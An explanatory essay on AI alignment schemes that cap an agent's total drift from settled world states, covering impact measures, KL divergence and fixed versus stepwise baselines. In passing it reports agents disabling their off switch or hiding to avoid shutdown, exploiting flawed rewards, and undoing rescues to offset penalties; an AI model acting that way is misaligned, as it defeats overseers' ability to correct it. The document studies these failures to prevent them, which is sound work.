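# Re-anchoring schemes that limit total drift from settled world states

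## Settled values and how small steps leave them behind

Re-anchoring schemes are proposals for keeping an AI agent from moving the world, through a series of small steps, into a state that nobody knows how to judge. They belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people care about. The agents are optimizers, which search among possible actions for the ones that score best on some objective. A natural way to make an optimizer cautious is to let it take only small steps, since people can compare the result of each step with the situation just before it. But small steps add up, and comparing each result only with the previous situation ignores where the agent started. Re-anchoring means measuring departure again from a chosen reference, and correcting or halting the agent when the departure is too large.

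Much of the measured evidence on such schemes comes from the narrower setting of language model training, where researchers track how far a model's policy, its rule for choosing what to write next, moves from the policy it had at the start of training. This drift is only an analogue of drift in the world, since either can be large while the other is zero.

### Where verdicts run out

A settled state is a state of the world on which people's values give a reasonably clear and stable verdict. In an unsettled state, those values are undefined or conflict, or the verdict depends on how someone phrases the question. Neither term means good or bad. A famine, for example, is settled because nearly everyone agrees that it is terrible.

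A single word gives the easiest example of why settled verdicts don't cover every case. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) imagines a child learning what "happy" means from plain cases: the millionaire with a loving family is happy, and the prisoner in chronic pain is not. The child can't tell from these cases whether happiness lies in how people rate their lives or in how much positive emotion they feel, because the two go together. In other cases they differ. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin American countries rank highest when the question is about positive emotion. Two people who learned the word from the same examples can therefore disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, yet agree on so many other comparisons that they never notice they hold different concepts.

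Alexander thinks morality works the same way, and he compares it to the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map. Several lines share one stretch of track, so a passenger on that stretch can board any train. After West Oakland the lines separate, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Similarly, people with utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but the universes they would build with unlimited power have almost nothing in common. The same conflict can occur within one person. Someone whose morality is to "follow all the lines at once" will find every destination past the junction repugnant by the standard of some other line. Alexander concedes that his title fits badly here, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas the ideal universe under one moral system may be an abomination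 under another.

The most common example in this literature is the willing slave race. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, considers beings who were created to serve and are glad to do it. The word "slave" ordinarily implies captivity and thwarted wishes, among other things, and some of these are missing here. Freeing the slaves is pointless, since they do not want freedom. Rewriting their desires so that they want it may be worse, since most people also object to forcibly altering minds. People remain quite sure that they do not want to be slaves themselves, but they can no longer rely on their preferences to decide what to do about this race now that it exists.

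Armstrong's *Models of preferences in distant situations* (2019) describes a world of "very lossy" uploads, brain emulations that resemble the living people they were copied from but don't match them. These copies might carry on human life, or human flourishing might have ended altogether. Armstrong advises avoiding that world without settling how human preferences would apply to it.

Armstrong argues against judging such a state by asking the people who would live in it. His example is a rich man who is asked how he would divide his money between saving and spending if he were poor. The man's present answer may be a bad prediction of what he would want in poverty. But what he would want in poverty is a preference that he does not have and may never have, and it depends on how he became poor. Medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a dubious investment might each leave him with different wishes.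 If an AI system controls how people reach a new state, their later judgment of it is partly the system's own product, which makes it weak evidence that the change was a good idea.

Even without manipulation, verdicts on unfamiliar cases can depend on chance. In Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution*, an AI chief executive steers its company into making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as companions and assistants. One person may think first of pets, another of servants, another of the ethics of human tissue, and whichever analogy comes to mind first may decide the verdict. Yet although chance affects how people extend their values to new cases, they seldom fail disastrously. Armstrong regards this as a skill that a very capable AI would need too, since it could hardly avoid unfamiliar cases altogether. An unsettled state is therefore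 one where judgment has become unreliable but not worthless.

### Armstrong's default penalty

Armstrong draws a rule from the slave race example. When the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer hold in a situation, an AI system automatically penalizes that situation and, at least initially, tries to avoid it. Under this rule, robots without consciousness are better than conscious and willing slaves, and vat-grown meat is better than livestock bred to want to be eaten. The penalty applies even if nobody can say what is wrong with the situation, and even if the person whose preferences the system serves never asked for the penalty.

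Other considerations can outweigh the penalty. Armstrong's example is sexuality, where the old web of connotations has already broken down and people may on reflection be content with the result. The rule decides only the cases that a person's other preferences, including preferences about how their values should develop, don't settle. He accepts that this creates a bias towards the status quo and defends it as prudent.

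A commenter under the post tested that bias by asking whether people who already lived in a world where nobody could conceive of liberty, and who were all happier for it, would have reason to switch to ours. If not, our attachment to the present seems to depend only on where we happen to start. Armstrong replied that the aim is to work out the values of actual people at an actual time, so those values do get special status, and a change that replaced them is a loss by those people's standards. He added that the rule locks in the moral status quo but lets the material one change. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks present values deserve no special status.

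The distinction between moral and material change matters for any scheme that limits drift by measuring distance. Armstrong wants to avoid morally ambiguous states, and he says explicitly that a state can be very different from ours without being ambiguous. He describes a world with spaceships and uploads but unchanged morality as "today's world - with lasers!" Because distance is only a proxy for ambiguity, a cap on it will forbid some harmless worlds like that one and may admit an ambiguous world that is close to ours. It is also hard to decide how to measure distance.

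Setting the size of the penalty is also harder than it sounds. Armstrong's *Toy model piece #3* (2019) describes a toy case with 202 possible worlds, each with 0 to 100 smiling people and either art or chocolate. If the AI does nothing, the result is 45 smiling people and art. The 11 worlds with art and 40 to 50 smiling people count as close to this default, and the other 191 count as distant. A preference for more smiles applies only among the close worlds. It scores them from −1 to 1 and gives every distant world 0. On that preference alone, the five close worlds with the fewest smiling people rank below all the distant ones.

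Armstrong then adds a second term that gives each close world 1 and each distant world −11/191, so that the scores sum to zero. Every close world now scores higher than every distant one, but only slightly. On a scale whose top is 2, the worst close world totals 0 and a distant world about −0.058. The margin is small because the penalty is divided among 191 worlds, and with a million distant worlds the same normalization would shrink it to about 0.00001. To fix this, Armstrong scales the penalty by a different standard from ordinary preferences. The real world has vastly more strange states than familiar ones, so any penalty of this kind will need separate scaling too.

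### Drift without a correct answer

How one understands the penalty depends on what one thinks is missing in an unsettled state. On the common view, people have definite values in such a state too, and the AI has merely failed to learn them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a preference-based approach as dominant in the theory and practice of the field, and lists preference change and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour among the approach's known problems. Within that approach, the worry about distant states usually takes the form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want from it once someone optimizes for it hard enough. The AI learns a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, which agrees with their true values under ordinary conditions. Optimization then pushes the world into states where the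 two differ.

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts on AI systems that learn human values, rejects the premise that humans have "True Values" for a proxy to miss. Humans are physical systems, so an observer must choose a model of a person and their environment before inferring what the person wants, and different models yield different wants. The closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, argues that even exact knowledge of someone's brain would allow more than one inference about their desires. We can therefore only compare one set of inferred values with another. These sets largely agree on familiar states, which is why the search for true values looks sensible there.

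In Steiner's restatement of the old worry, optimization can still do harm by driving the world to states where reasonable models of human preference contradict each other, or where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences at all. He holds that an optimizer would find the notion of human preference breaking down there, not some indescribable paradise that an AI could reach by understanding us well enough.

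Steiner's claim that there is nothing to recover depends on whether moral facts exist independently of our conception of morality. Alexander points to this condition when he limits his own puzzle to people who, like him, think morality has to do with that conception. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can say that a right course exists even in a strange state, whether or not our intuitions lead us to it, and that drift away from it is error. But this belief doesn't provide a method for finding the right course, and until somebody has one, a moral realist who oversees an optimizer is in much the same practical position as Steiner.

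The disagreement bears on how long Armstrong's penalty should last. Another commenter under his post argued that the rule needs no axiom because it follows from the mathematics of maximizing an uncertain estimate. An optimizer brings about whichever state it rates highest, so it will pick a strange state that it badly overrates, whereas underrating a state only means a missed opportunity. If 1,000 possible worlds are all worth nothing, and the estimates of their worth have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking world will on average seem to be worth about 3.2. Guessing low where estimates are poor corrects for this, and an optimizer that handles its uncertainty properly needs no separate penalty. On Steiner's view, better estimation is not enough, because the models may still disagree after all the facts are in. Staying where they agree is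 then itself something people want, and more data would not make it redundant.

If an overseer could approximate people's true values, it could score every new state against them, treat any shortfall as error and correct it, however far the world had drifted. Without true values, no such score exists outside the settled region, so nobody can measure drift as error against a correct answer. An overseer can still measure how much reasonable models of what people want disagree, and how far the world is from a state on which verdicts were clear. Re-anchoring schemes try to limit that distance.

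### How a step limit fails

Suppose a single number measures how far the world is from a settled starting state, and verdicts stay clear up to a distance of 1. A step limit caps how far each action may move the world from the state just before it. A limit of 0.01 looks strict, because one action can cover at most a hundredth of that distance.

If every step points the same way, the agent reaches the edge after 100 steps and is outside it after 101. The check on the last step measures a movement of 0.01, the same as on the first. Getting outside takes a little over three months at one action a day and under two minutes at one action a second.

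An agent with no direction takes far longer. Suppose it starts at 0 on a line and a coin toss decides whether each whole step goes left or right. Zhou (2023), in lecture notes for a statistics course at Texas A&M University, proves that such a walk leaves the interval between a negative number *a* and a positive number *b* after −*ab* steps on average. With *a* = −100 and *b* = 100, that is 10,000 steps. The proof uses the fact that the square of the walker's position grows on average by exactly 1 with each step. The square is 10,000 at the exit, so the average number of steps must also be 10,000. The same reasoning gives roughly the same figure in many dimensions, provided each step has the same length and a random direction. Some walks are much quicker than the average, and about half of those on the line have left the interval by step 7,600.

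Real optimizers fall between these extremes, and a slight lean brings them much closer to the faster one. If the coin comes up "right" 55 times in 100, the walk leaves after about 1,000 steps, a tenth of the time that a fair coin needs. The overrated strange states described above could plausibly give an optimizer such a lean, even if nobody built it to seek out strangeness. It would only have to take steps towards states whose value it overestimates slightly more often than steps away from them.

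Smaller steps delay the exit but don't prevent it. With a limit of 0.001 per step, the directed agent takes 1,000 steps to leave and the wandering one takes a million. Tightening the limit tenfold therefore multiplies the number of steps by a hundred for aimless drift but only by ten for steady pursuit of a goal, which is the case that matters more.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Alexander gives an everyday example of this pattern. A player of the computer game *Civilization* decides at midnight to play ten more minutes, decides the same at ten past, and is still playing at sunrise. Each time, the player weighs ten minutes of play against ten minutes of sleep, and each decision seems reasonable. Alexander suggests committing early in the evening to stop at midnight, so that the later choice is whether to keep a limit already set.

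Two measures of travel help distinguish what the step limit controls from what it doesn't. Displacement is the distance between the present state and the fixed starting state. Path length is the sum of all step sizes, including steps the agent later reversed. Three histories, all with steps of 0.01, show how much the two can differ.

| History | Steps | Path length | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
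| Straight to the edge | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway to the edge and back | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Random walk to the edge | about 10,000 | about 100 | 1 |

A step limit treats all three alike. It does guarantee that after *n* steps the path length is at most 0.01 × *n*, and displacement never exceeds path length. By the hundredth step, the displacement this allows spans the whole settled region, so the limit no longer protects any of it.

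An overseer measures departure from a reference, or baseline, which can be a state, a policy or a set of judgments. With the starting state as a fixed reference and a cap of 1, the overseer refuses step 101 of the straight path, because it would bring the displacement to 1.01. With a moving reference that the overseer resets to the current state every ten steps, the measured departure never exceeds 0.10, so the cap never stops the agent. A step limit is the extreme case, in which the overseer resets the reference after every action.

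Four kinds of scheme try to limit the total departure. Baseline schemes penalize or forbid departure from a fixed, moving or hybrid reference. Periodic re-validation lets the agent run for a while, then checks the state it has reached against the original reference. Budgets and tripwires cap total displacement or path length in advance, and trigger a halt, a rollback or a review when the agent reaches the cap. Rate limits slow change to the pace of human deliberation, so that people have time to judge each new state before the agent moves on.

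## How distance from a settled state is measured

Every scheme that caps total drift needs a measure of how far the world has moved from its settled state. The world can differ from that state in countless ways, so a designer has to choose what to count. Researchers have proposed counting states the agent can no longer reach, goals it has become better or worse at achieving, changes in a long list of facts about the world, and differences between the agent's policy and a reference policy. Another option is to measure how much several models of human preference differ in their evaluations of the new state. The choice matters because two reasonable measures can differ on which of two outcomes is farther from the settled state.

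### Changes in features of the world

Every action changes the whole world in some physical sense, if only by moving atoms, and the changes spread with time. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want a measure that ignores most of these changes because they hardly matter, such as a slight shift in the position of the US president's atoms. They describe the world coarsely, with a list of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that match on the whole list count as the same.

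The AI system then estimates how likely each combination of values would be if someone switched it on, and how likely if it had stayed off. Its impact is the largest gap between the two probabilities over all combinations *v*:

impact = max | P(*v* given on) − P(*v* given off) |

Comparing probabilities instead of actual outcomes keeps chaotic effects from inflating the measured impact. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the two sets of probabilities barely differ and the measured impact stays small. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a long and varied enough list would make it impossible to gain great power without disturbing something on it.

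When the list is long, the formula can give a low value even for very different futures. Suppose the world would end up in one of a million equally likely combinations with the AI off, and in one of a million other equally likely combinations with it on. The two futures have no outcome in common, yet the largest gap in probability is one in a million. The measure gives a high value only if one of the futures is concentrated on a few combinations, as it would be if an AI forced the world into one precise arrangement. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions, and adding up the gaps instead of taking the largest would fix this case.

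The formula also ignores how far a quantity moves. A stock exchange that closes slightly higher and one that collapses have both simply changed their value. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this literature, restate the proposal so that size counts. For a state *s* and a reference state *b*, with features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the distance is the expected value of the largest difference in any feature:

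distance(*s*, *b*) = E[ max | φᵢ(*s*) − φᵢ(*b*) | ]

Combining changes in different variables into a single distance requires a common scale, such as how many points on the stock exchange equal one degree of temperature. Any measure based on a list of variables also misses changes that don't affect the variables on the list. For example, the arrival of a race of willing slaves might not affect the air pressure in Dhaka, so measuring that pressure could fail to detect it.

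### What the agent can still do

A designer can ask what the agent has made impossible instead of listing features. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of one state from another as the expected value of γ*ᵏ*, where *k* is the number of steps the agent needs by the best route and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Reachability is near 1 for a state close by and 0 for a state the agent can never reach. When γ equals 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting there.

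The most obvious use of this is to check how easily the agent can return to the reference state. But that check reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases counts no more than breaking one. Relative reachability looks at all *N* possible states *x* and averages the losses:

distance(*s*, *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max( R(*b* → *x*) − R(*s* → *x*), 0 )

Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions in a gridworld, a simulated world of a few squares, where the agent must move a box to reach its goal. Pushing the box right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable, while pushing it down wedges it permanently in a corner. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position, so the simple check gave both pushes the same maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability, it took the longer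 one, because a box in the corner makes more states unreachable.

Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer supplies *K* auxiliary reward functions, and *V*ᵢ is the most reward that the agent could collect if it pursued the *i*-th of them. Krakovna and colleagues write the measure as the average change in these values:

distance(*s*, *b*) = (1/*K*) × Σ | *V*ᵢ(*b*) − *V*ᵢ(*s*) |

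*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the idea. Its method compares the values of a set of auxiliary goals after an action with their values after doing nothing at that moment. It adds up the differences, divides the sum by the total value under inaction, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts that from the agent's reward. This measures the effect of a single step, so measuring displacement from a settled state requires a fixed baseline *b*. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In one gridworld, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others.

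The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. If it hides in the factory, it keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalize hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured change against a world in which the agent does nothing. Agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses did not.

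This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a robot works in a building where ten situations are possible. From the reference state it can bring about six of them with certainty, so reachability is 1 for those six and 0 for the other four. In one outcome the robot breaks a vase and loses one of the six. In the other it obtains a master key, which it could hand back, so it keeps all six and gains three more. For attainable utility, suppose each situation has one auxiliary goal, worth 1 if the robot can bring that situation about and 0 if it can't.

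| Outcome | Situations lost | Situations gained | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vase | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Master key | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Relative reachability puts the broken vase farther from the reference than the master key, while attainable utility puts the key three times as far away as the vase. A feature list that recorded only whether the vase was whole and whether the robot held the key would count them as equally far, with one change each. Someone worried about the agent's growing power would prefer the attainable utility ranking. But whether people can judge the outcome has little to do with either the reachability or the utility ranking. Nearly everyone can judge a broken vase, for example, even though relative reachability ranks it as the farther state.

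Naiff and Goel call both measures indexical because they depend on what the particular agent can do. When γ is 1, an agent that had transformed everyone's life would register no loss of reachability as long as it could reverse the change. The exact form of relative reachability also takes too much computation to use outside gridworlds, and it gives every state equal weight even though people care about some far more than others. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) relaxes attainable utility by allowing arbitrary scoring functions in place of the values *V*ᵢ, though the designer still has to choose them. Its method also adjusts λ while the system runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

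### KL divergence, and why its steps do not add up

In language model training, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which compares probability distributions instead of states. For a new distribution P and a reference Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) × ln( P(*x*) / Q(*x*) )

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *x*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain the measure in terms of evidence. If an observer watches actions that come from P and wonders whether P or Q produced them, the divergence is the average amount of evidence for P that the observer gains. To compare two policies, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) takes the divergence between their choices in each state and averages it over the states that the new policy visits.

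KL divergence heavily penalizes actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If the reference takes some action once in a million times, a policy that always takes it in the same situation has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. If the reference never takes it, the divergence is infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this makes the measure useless for their comparison of worlds, since "the AI was switched on" has probability 1 in one world and 0 in the other.

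It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though. Suppose a policy chooses between two options and takes the first with probability 0.01. Training raises that probability to 0.1 and later to 0.5. The first step measures

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 ≈ 0.14 nats

and the second, by the same formula, about 0.51. Together they come to about 0.66 nats. Measured directly from the start, however, the change from 0.01 to 0.5 is about 1.61 nats, almost two and a half times as much. The measure isn't symmetric either, and going back from 0.5 to 0.01 comes to only 0.64.

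As steps get smaller, the sum of their KL divergences falls further below the divergence from the start. For small changes, KL divergence shrinks with the square of the step, so halving a step cuts its divergence to about a quarter, and taking twice as many steps about halves the total. If training makes the same overall change in a hundred suitably spaced steps, their divergences sum to slightly under 0.01 nats, while the divergence from the start is still 1.61. An overseer can't use this sum as an upper limit on displacement, as they could use path length with an ordinary distance, so they have to measure from the start.

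Cohen and colleagues give an extreme case. A trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model that imitates this person takes it with probability 0.005. The model's error is only about 0.005 nats when measured from the person to the model. An agent that copies the model perfectly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes. A small divergence from an approximate reference therefore guarantees very little about the divergence from the original.

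The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns unprecedented events. Their reference is an idealized imitator that weighs every computer program that could have produced the trusted behaviour so far. When something happens for the first time, the imitator has no evidence of how people would respond, so it must assign some probability to simple courses of action that they would never take. An agent can wait for such an event and then pursue nearly the maximum reward. Its total divergence stays below a limit that depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the event and the goal, however safe the people were. More training data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty and found that it exploited the probability its reference model assigned to simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not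 catastrophic. This weakness matters for re-anchoring because unprecedented events are also where people's verdicts are most likely to be unclear.

### Near in policy, far in the world

A policy that stays close to its reference can still move the world far from its settled state. The coin described earlier, which comes up "right" 55 times in 100, differs from a fair coin by only 0.005 nats per toss, but it takes the walker out of the settled region about ten times as fast. Divergence adds up over a single policy's successive actions, though not over successive revisions of the policy. The roughly 1,000 tosses before the walker exits therefore total about 5 nats. An overseer who looks at this total is more likely to notice the difference than one who looks at the average per action.

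The measured distance can also grow when nothing that anyone cares about has changed. If the reference writes "begin" and "start" equally often and the new policy always writes "start", the two differ by 0.69 nats at every such choice.

To measure where a policy leads, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare occupancy measures. The occupancy of a state *s* and an action *a* is the share of its time that the policy spends taking that action in that state, with later times discounted by γ:

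μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × E[ Σ γ*ᵗ* × 1(state *s* and action *a* at time *t*) ]

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. One test used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy gives insulin and its proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money. One policy stayed close to the reference in its actions and was only somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

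The true reward reflects patients' health, and values nearer zero are better. In thousands, the reference policy scored −72.6, and a policy trained on the proxy with no penalty scored −599. A KL penalty on actions prevented that drop, but even at its best setting it reached only −73.4, no better than the reference policy. A KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on actions fail to guarantee, for environments in general, how well a policy will do on the true reward.

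Distance between actions and distance between outcomes coincide in one important case, reinforcement learning from human feedback where each episode ends after one reply. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of a language model's replies, then train the language model against it. The single reply is both the model's whole action and the whole measured outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two distances to diverge once developers trained models over longer conversations or with tools. Even with single replies, the measurement covers only the text, not what readers do with it.

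Results on policy drift therefore apply only partly to drift in the world. They can show how a cap or a change of reference affects a measured divergence and the policy's rewards, but they can't show that people know how to judge the world a low-divergence policy produces.

### When distance and moral distance come apart

Designers who compare world states instead of actions must still decide which differences matter. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen and others toxic compounds. If the toxic reaction produces less waste by weight, the system receives a smaller penalty for choosing it. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because the system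 then either keeps choosing the lighter waste or shuts the plant down.

Physical measures fail even worse on a larger scale. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realizes its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change in comparison if change were measured by the mass displaced.

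Statistical distance has a similar problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in gridworlds: a frozen safe policy, one that exploited a flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. The researchers then looked for a weight on occupancy distance from the frozen policy that would make the policy trained on the true reward rank above the other two. With KL divergence as the distance, two of the four environments had no such weight in any of ten training runs. This can happen when the exploit and the real improvement are equally far from the frozen policy. If they score 10 and 8 on the flawed reward, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each, and the exploit stays 2 points ahead whatever the weight.

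This result doesn't contradict the glucose experiment, because occupancy distance helps only when harmful policies visit more unusual states than helpful ones do.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that any measure of deviation needs some notion of value, for example in the choice of auxiliary goals. But people began penalizing impact because nobody knows how to specify everything that matters, and writing down a notion of value brings that difficulty back. A re-anchoring scheme can work with a less complete specification, because it only has to determine whether people's verdicts on a new state are still clear, not whether the state is good.

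### Disagreement among models of preference

One way to estimate that is to train several models on people's judgments of familiar states, ask each to score the new state, and see how far the scores spread. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same procedure for panels of models that score a language model's responses. After putting the scores on a common scale, they define the disagreement among *J* models with scores *r*ⱼ and mean score *r̄* as

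D = (1/*J*) × Σ (*r*ⱼ − *r̄*)²

Disagreement between models about states of the world comes closer than the other four measures to what the overseer wants to know. Suppose five models score an ordinary day in the present world at 7, 7, 8, 7 and 6, a disagreement of 0.4. They might score Armstrong's world with spaceships and uploads but today's morality at 8, 7, 8, 9 and 8, which gives the same disagreement. For his world of very lossy uploads, they might give 9, 2, 8, 1 and 5, a disagreement of 10. A cap on disagreement would then exclude the world of lossy uploads, which people can't judge, but allow the one with today's morality, which is also distant but which they can judge.

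The measure fails if the models share an error. Suppose they all learned from examples in which contented people smile, and so they all score a world where surgeons have fixed everyone's face in a smile 6 points too high. They give it 9, 8, 9, 10 and 9 instead of 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3, but the disagreement is 0.4 either way. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone, because raising the true quality of a response by any amount and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged.

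Adding models doesn't help much. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance 4 and a private part with variance 1. By Afrin and Shihab's formulas, five models have an expected disagreement of 0.8, while the error in their mean score has a variance of 4.2. With a hundred models, the figures are 0.99 and 4.01. The disagreement reflects only the private part, which averaging mostly removes.

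*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found shared errors in practice. One reward model picked the best of several responses, and other reward models then scored that response. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model overrated it, while models from different pretraining runs agreed with them much less. Varying the pretraining would therefore make a panel more informative. But even models with nothing else in common would learn from judgments about roughly the same familiar world, and could make the same mistakes when extending those judgments to an unfamiliar one.

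The proof assumes that each response has a true quality, and Steiner denies that human values supply one. On his view, the problem is instead that the models may agree only because the designer left out reasonable models that would have disagreed. With five near-copies of one model, for example, every state would count as settled.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy is an outside source of judgments whose errors are independent of the models' errors. It takes two such sources, independent of each other, because with only one, noise in its judgments can't be distinguished from an error that all the models share. People can provide these judgments for familiar states, but in an unsettled state an overseer can no longer rely on people's judgments to find out whether the models share an error.

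## Fixed and moving baselines

Measuring distance takes two states, and researchers who study the side effects of AI agents have mostly chosen the second from three candidates. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

reward − β × distance(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *b*ₜ is the baseline for that step, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Let *I*(*s*) be the state that follows *s* if the agent does nothing for one step, and *I*ᵗ(*s*) the state after *t* such steps. The three baselines are then

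initial state: *b*ₜ = *s*₀

inaction: *b*ₜ = *I*ᵗ(*s*₀)

stepwise inaction: *b*ₜ = *I*(*s*ₜ₋₁)

The initial state is the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, nobody ever switched the AI on, so even the effects of its presence count. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action.

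The inaction baseline changes over time, but it counts as a fixed reference because the agent's actions can't alter it. Only the stepwise baseline changes with the agent's actions.

### One conveyor belt, three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare the baselines in a gridworld with a conveyor belt. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions and carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. Suppose the vase would break at step 3, and the agent lifts it off at step 1 and then stands still. By step 5 the three comparisons look like this:

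| Baseline | Vase in the baseline at step 5 | Penalty for leaving the vase alone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Whole, at its starting place on the belt | Small, for the change of place |
| Inaction | Broken | Large, and repeated at every later step |
| Stepwise inaction | Whole, off the belt | None |

The initial state works well as a baseline here, because the vase was whole at the start and should stay whole. But suppose the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's task is to reach a square elsewhere in the room. Eating it would change the world from its initial state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can have it. Researchers call this interference. Krakovna and colleagues observed it with both relative reachability and attainable utility. In one of Turner and colleagues' test gridworlds, an agent with this baseline blocked a pallet on its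 way to a person. A cap on distance creates the same incentive as a penalty, because an agent that must stop once the world has moved too far from its initial state has a reason to prevent changes.

The inaction baseline removes the motive for interference, because the customer eats the sushi in the inaction world too. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) define the motive as present when doing nothing is not the best course for an agent rewarded only by the side-effect term. They prove that their method, which uses the inaction baseline, avoids this motive in any world without randomness. In the sushi room, an agent that earned extra reward for staying able to complete future tasks took the dish in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a small neural network estimated the extra reward, the agent took the dish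 at a rate of 0.64 per episode without a baseline and 0.05 with one.

In the vase example, however, the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for saving the vase. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the penalty applies at every step from then on. Krakovna and colleagues gave a reward of 50 for the rescue and ran each episode for 20 steps. Suppose the agent loses 2 points per step for an intact vase once the baseline vase has broken. If it leaves the vase off the belt, it loses 36 over steps 3 to 20, for a total of 14. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 5, it loses only 4, for a total of 46. The agent therefore collects its reward and then destroys the vase. Most of the penalties they tested with this baseline produced this behavior, which is called offsetting. One exception was relative reachability without discounting, which counts only permanent losses. Lifting the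 vase off the belt is reversible, so under that measure the agent has no penalty to offset.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for the rescued vase, since skipping the last action would also have left it off the belt. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues paired with this baseline did well in both the vase and the sushi rooms. The stepwise baseline remains a common choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it penalizes each action's effects only once and does not penalize inaction.

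### How the stepwise baseline permits unbounded drift

The feature that prevents offsetting also removes any limit on total drift. In the earlier example, the agent moves 0.01 in the same direction at every step. If nothing else changes, the stepwise baseline is the previous state, so the penalty for each step is always β × 0.01. A step that earns more reward than that is worth taking no matter how far the agent has already drifted.

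The distance from either fixed baseline at step *t* is 0.01 × *t*. Over 100 steps, the distances add up to 1 under the stepwise baseline and 50.5 under a fixed one. Over 1,000 steps, they add up to 10 and 5,005.

With an ordinary distance in a world that is otherwise still, the stepwise penalties add up to the length of the agent's path. They penalize movement regardless of how far the agent is from the start, so an agent that has gone too far incurs as much penalty coming back as it did leaving. A fixed baseline encourages the agent to return, because every step towards the start lowers the penalty at all later steps. But it doesn't bound displacement, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Bounding displacement requires a cap on distance from the start, since a cap on distance from the stepwise baseline limits only the size of each step.

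It is possible to penalize each effect once without losing track of the start. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty on the change in distance from a baseline between one step and the next:

γ × distance(*s*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) − distance(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

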